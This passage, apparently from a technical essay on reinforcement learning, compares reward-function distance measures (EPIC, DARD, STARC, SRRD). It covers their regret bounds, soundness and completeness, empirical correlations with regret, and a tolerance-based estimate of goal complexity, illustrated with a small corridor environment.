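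| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separates the good from the bad and ranks them in the same order whichever moves are used to compute it. The last row is a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to fool the method. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert's almost never do, so in two of the three columns this reward is very close to the true one. Yet an agent trained on it does as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward. Mixing the two sources of moves reveals the difference, because the expert gets around the wall and the random moves then stray from the direct route.

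A distance is most useful if it limits how much can go wrong. The quantity to limit is regret, the return lost by one reward's standard when another reward picks the policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R₁ of using R₂'s optimal policy is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where K measures how thinly the coverage distribution covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. With equal coverage of every combination, K is at most |S|²|A|, which is 50 in the corridor. Even if ‖R₁‖₂ is an average over all combinations, about 0.14 for the sparse reward, the bound comes to over 1,100 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 1 here, so the bound is only informative for distances below 0.001. In exchange, it holds for any transition probabilities, including those of environments that nobody has tried.

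### Sound and complete distances

The factor ‖R₁‖₂ causes a deeper problem than a large constant. It grows with rewards that have no effect on behaviour, such as those for impossible moves. Skalse and colleagues argue that one should compare a loss with the range of returns actually available, from the worst policy to the best. They call a distance d *sound* in an environment if some constant U satisfies

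J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). In words, suppose someone moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. By R₁'s standard, the loss is then at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of everything that was at stake. This covers every such change of policy, whereas the EPIC bound of Gleave and colleagues covers only optimal policies.

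EPIC isn't sound, as a small change to the corridor's rewards shows. Suppose the sparse reward and its negative both also give 100 for jumping from state 0 straight to state 3. The agent can't make that jump, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the shared 100 dominates both canonical forms, and the EPIC distance is about 0.01 with equal coverage of all 50 combinations. An agent that optimizes the second reward never leaves, which is the worst possible behavior under the first. Replacing 100 with a larger number brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, while the relative regret stays at its maximum. The bound with ‖R₁‖₂ still holds only because ‖R₁‖₂ grows too.

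The opposite failure is a large distance between rewards that never lead to different choices. A distance is *complete* if, for some positive constant L, every two rewards have a pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

(If neither reward distinguishes any policies, the distance must be zero.) A large distance then guarantees that some change of policy loses a lot of reward. EPIC doesn't give this guarantee either. The previous section gave two readings of "1 for entering state 4", one with a single entry and one that also covers impossible jumps to the exit. Every policy earns the same reward under both, but EPIC puts them 0.60 apart.

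Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference and regret is always zero. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the distance relative to one environment. They use the name STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) for any distance that follows the recipe with a suitable norm and metric and a linear canonical form, such as VAL, that removes both shaping and S'-redistribution. They prove that every such distance is sound and complete. They also show that it is zero exactly when two rewards have the same policy order, which follows from the policy-order theorem. The distance between any two rewards is therefore zero in an environment where actions make no difference.

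Soundness covers policy changes that a comparison of optimal policies would miss. The bonus of 0.1 for moving right doesn't change the corridor's optimal policy, so an agent that learns that policy loses nothing. But suppose an agent starts in state 0, leaves it with a probability of only 11.8% per move, and then walks straight out. It earns 0.417 under the sparse reward and 0.614 with the bonus. An agent that walks to state 3 and then moves between states 2 and 3 forever earns nothing under the sparse reward and 0.616 with the bonus. Training on the reward with the bonus could therefore move an agent from the first policy to the second, which would lose 57% of the available return under the sparse reward. The distance between the two rewards is 0.20, so U must be at least 2.8 in this corridor.

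### How large the constant is

The soundness proof shows that U exists but doesn't give its value. For one choice of norms, we can calculate that value from the steps of the proof. We normalise by the range of returns, max J − min J, which Skalse and colleagues show is a legitimate norm on canonical rewards, and measure the distance δ as the largest difference in any single entry.

1. If no entry differs by more than δ, no policy's score differs by more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).
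2. If the second reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then π₁ can be ahead under the first reward by at most twice that, because each of the two scores can be off by δ/(1 − γ).
3. Undoing the normalisation multiplies the lead by the range of returns.

So U = 2/(1 − γ) is large enough, which is 20 at a discount of 0.9 and 40 at 0.95. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% in the corridor, this distance must be at most 0.005. The guarantee is simple but strict, and normalising this way requires finding the best and worst policies, which is the planning that these distances were meant to avoid.

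The constants depend on the choice of norm. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two sound and complete distances are each at most a fixed multiple of the other. This resembles the invariance theorem for description length, except that the constant there is added rather than multiplied. Neither result guarantees that the constant is small.

### When some rewards are missing or meaningless

Removing redistribution requires knowing the transition probabilities, or at least being able to sample moves and estimate a policy's value. DARD and a more recent distance use less information. DARD computes its averages from moves that are possible according to a model of the environment, then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

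Wulfe and colleagues tested whether DARD compares learned rewards better than EPIC does. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. They built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on every possible move and returns random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did well, and DARD put it at a distance of 0 from the true reward, while EPIC put it at 0.64. The second test used a simulated robot arm and two rewards, one learned from comparisons and one from labels. Agents trained on them scored 33 and 82, respectively. EPIC, with random moves as coverage, ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, at distances of 0.165 and 0.182 from the true reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, although the gap between those distances barely reflects how different the agents were. DARD worked almost as well with a learned model of the environment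 as with the real one.

DARD has trouble where all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, because the noise in a learned reward can be larger than the differences DARD compares. Skalse and colleagues also found that DARD isn't complete in an environment with three states in a loop, where two rewards that are both zero on every possible move have a positive DARD distance.

A program may also lack data. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The usual estimate of EPIC's canonical form adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be with full coverage. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* measures the resulting error in an example with eight states, in which every move earns 1 plus random shaping. The canonical value of a given move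 should be the same whatever the potential. Over 1,000 random potentials, its standard deviation was 0 with every move present, 2.84 with a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

The paper's alternative, Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the moves that follow s and s' in the data, as DARD does, and over the data as a whole, as EPIC does. These averages alone would not remove all the shaping, so SRRD adds four more, taken one step later, that cancel the rest. The cancellation is exact if every reward in the formula is available. If some are missing, the argument that SRRD is more robust than the other distances assumes that the missing rewards are mostly for pairs of states that don't follow each other, which seems reasonable for data from real runs.

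The experiments range from gridworlds to the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. In the last experiment, a nearest-neighbour classifier sorted agents by rewards inferred from their behaviour. The paper reports that rewards from the same agent were closer together under SRRD than under EPIC and DARD, and rewards from different agents were further apart. The paper leaves out STARC because estimating a policy's value can take about as long as training a policy. SRRD cancels only shaping, so two rewards that differ by redistribution still count as different.

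### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, each combining a canonical form, a norm and a way of measuring distance. They generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards. For every pair, they computed the regret between the two optimal policies as a share of the available range, and correlated it with each distance.

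| Canonical form | No normalising, L² | Both steps with L² | Both steps with L¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL | 0.146 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The top left entry is plain L² distance. For these rewards, normalising alone roughly doubled the correlation. Canonicalising helped only in combination with normalising, and lowered the correlation on its own. Scale may have mattered so much because the researchers had multiplied most of the rewards by a random number between 0 and 10.

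VAL is the only form in the table that meets the STARC definition, and its correlation was at least 0.7 with every normalisation tested. EPIC's fell to 0.052 with one pair of norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution, so it isn't a STARC metric. That result used a norm that gives impossible moves no weight, which Skalse and colleagues think may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. With a different pair of norms, the same version had a correlation of −0.035.

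These correlations are strong, but the experiment used rewards that mostly consist of random numbers. It doesn't cover goals that people care about, which tend to have more structure. It also leaves out the STARC metrics with the smallest canonical forms, which have tighter regret bounds but required too much computation.

In larger environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, which biases the estimate. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target. They compared the true reward with a shaped version of it, a version with a second, less important target, a random reward, and the negative of the true reward. The estimates were 0.90, 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The order is right, but the first number should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise in either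 direction increases it.

An estimated distance of 0.9 between two rewards might mean that they express different goals, or that they express the same goal and the data are noisy. A sensible check is to shape one of the rewards with a random potential and estimate the distance between the original and the shaped version. The estimate for the two rewards is evidence that their goals differ only if it is clearly above this baseline.

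### Counting with a tolerance

A distance doesn't measure simplicity. After normalising with the L² norm, every goal has size 1, so every goal is at distance 1 from the zero reward, however long or short its description. What a distance can do is relax the minimum. Let the *tolerant complexity* of a reward R in an environment E be

K_ε(R) = min K(R′|E) over all R′ with d(R, R′) ≤ ε.

With a STARC metric and ε = 0, this measure equals the class complexity from earlier, because reward functions at distance zero order policies the same way. Raising ε can let in simpler goals that nearly agree with R, so the complexity can only fall or stay the same.

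Learned rewards need this tolerance. The corridor's reward with a mistaken penalty of 0.3 takes two entries, or 23 bits in the simple code, and no shaping removes the second entry. The sparse reward is at a distance of 0.30 from it, so the complexity falls to 11 bits at a tolerance just above 0.30. The reward with a bonus of 0.1 for moving right has no equivalent with fewer than four entries, so its complexity is 45 bits, but this falls to 11 bits at a tolerance just above 0.20.

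Soundness limits the harm done by the substitution. Put R in the place of R₁ and the simple stand-in R′ in the place of R₂, and let π₁ be R's best policy and π₂ the best policy for R′. Since R′ ranks its own best policy at least as high as π₁, the condition holds and

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · ε · (max J − min J).

Planning with R′ as the description of the agent's goal therefore loses at most a fraction Uε of the available return. If U = 20, this bound is uninformative for any tolerance ε of 0.05 or more, because Uε is then at least 1, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

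The tolerance has to stay below 1 for the L² version, because at 1 the zero reward is within the tolerance of every goal and the minimum is again a constant. Also, "nearly the same goal" doesn't divide rewards into separate groups as "the same goal" does. If R₁ is within ε of R₂ and R₂ is within ε of R₃, then R₁ may be up to 2ε from R₃.

### How many goals are there to tell apart?

With a tolerance, the number of distinguishable goals in an environment is finite and can be estimated. The count below is derived from the geometry of STARC and is not a published result.

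Canonical rewards fill a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and dividing by the L² norm puts every one except zero on the unit sphere in that space. For the random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, the space has 96 dimensions and the surface of the sphere has 95. Covering a 95-dimensional surface with patches of radius ε takes roughly (1/ε)⁹⁵ patches. At ε = 0.1, the number of bits needed to pick one patch is therefore about

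95 × log₂ 10 ≈ 95 × 3.3 ≈ 316.

The constant in front of (1/ε)⁹⁵ adds a further term, which we can bound from below and above. A patch of radius ε covers less than half of ε⁹⁵ of the surface, so at least 317 bits are necessary. For the upper bound, we choose goals one at a time, each more than ε from all the earlier ones, until every remaining goal is within ε of a chosen one. Balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen goals don't overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 2/ε)⁹⁶ = 21⁹⁶ goals, or about 422 bits.

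A fixed program can build such a list for any environment, so no goal in this one has a tolerant complexity above 422 bits plus a constant. Without the tolerance, complexity had no upper limit, because a goal's rewards could depend on a million arbitrary digits. Most goals also come close to the lower figure. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ programs of up to 300 bits, and each covers at most one patch, so if we draw goals evenly from the sphere, fewer than one in 48,000 has a tolerant complexity of 300 bits or less.

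This gives a scale for judging whether a goal is simple. In such an environment, a reward with a single entry takes 20 bits, 12 for the move and 8 for the value, which is far fewer than the typical 316. The corridor has only four dimensions, one for each state before the exit, and the same two bounds give between 11 and 18 bits. At that tolerance, 18 bits are enough to number every goal in the corridor, so the sparse reward's 11 bits hardly distinguish it from the others.

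The count is sensitive to the tolerance ε. Halving ε adds 95 bits in the larger environment. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% with U = 40 requires ε = 0.0025, which raises the leading term from 316 bits to about 821. Switching to another STARC metric can have a similar effect, because a constant factor in the distance acts like a change in ε. Two observers can therefore compare their tolerant complexities only if they have agreed on a metric as well as a language.

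They also have to agree on the environment. A tolerance of 0.31 removes the mistaken penalty for moving left from state 1, but that penalty changes the agent's choice once the second exit from the previous section opens. The distance computed for the original corridor gives no guarantee for the altered one, because soundness only covers the transition probabilities used to compute the distance. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. An observer who doesn't know that environment can use EPIC, whose bound holds for all transition probabilities, but its guarantee is weaker and moves that may never be possible can affect the distance.
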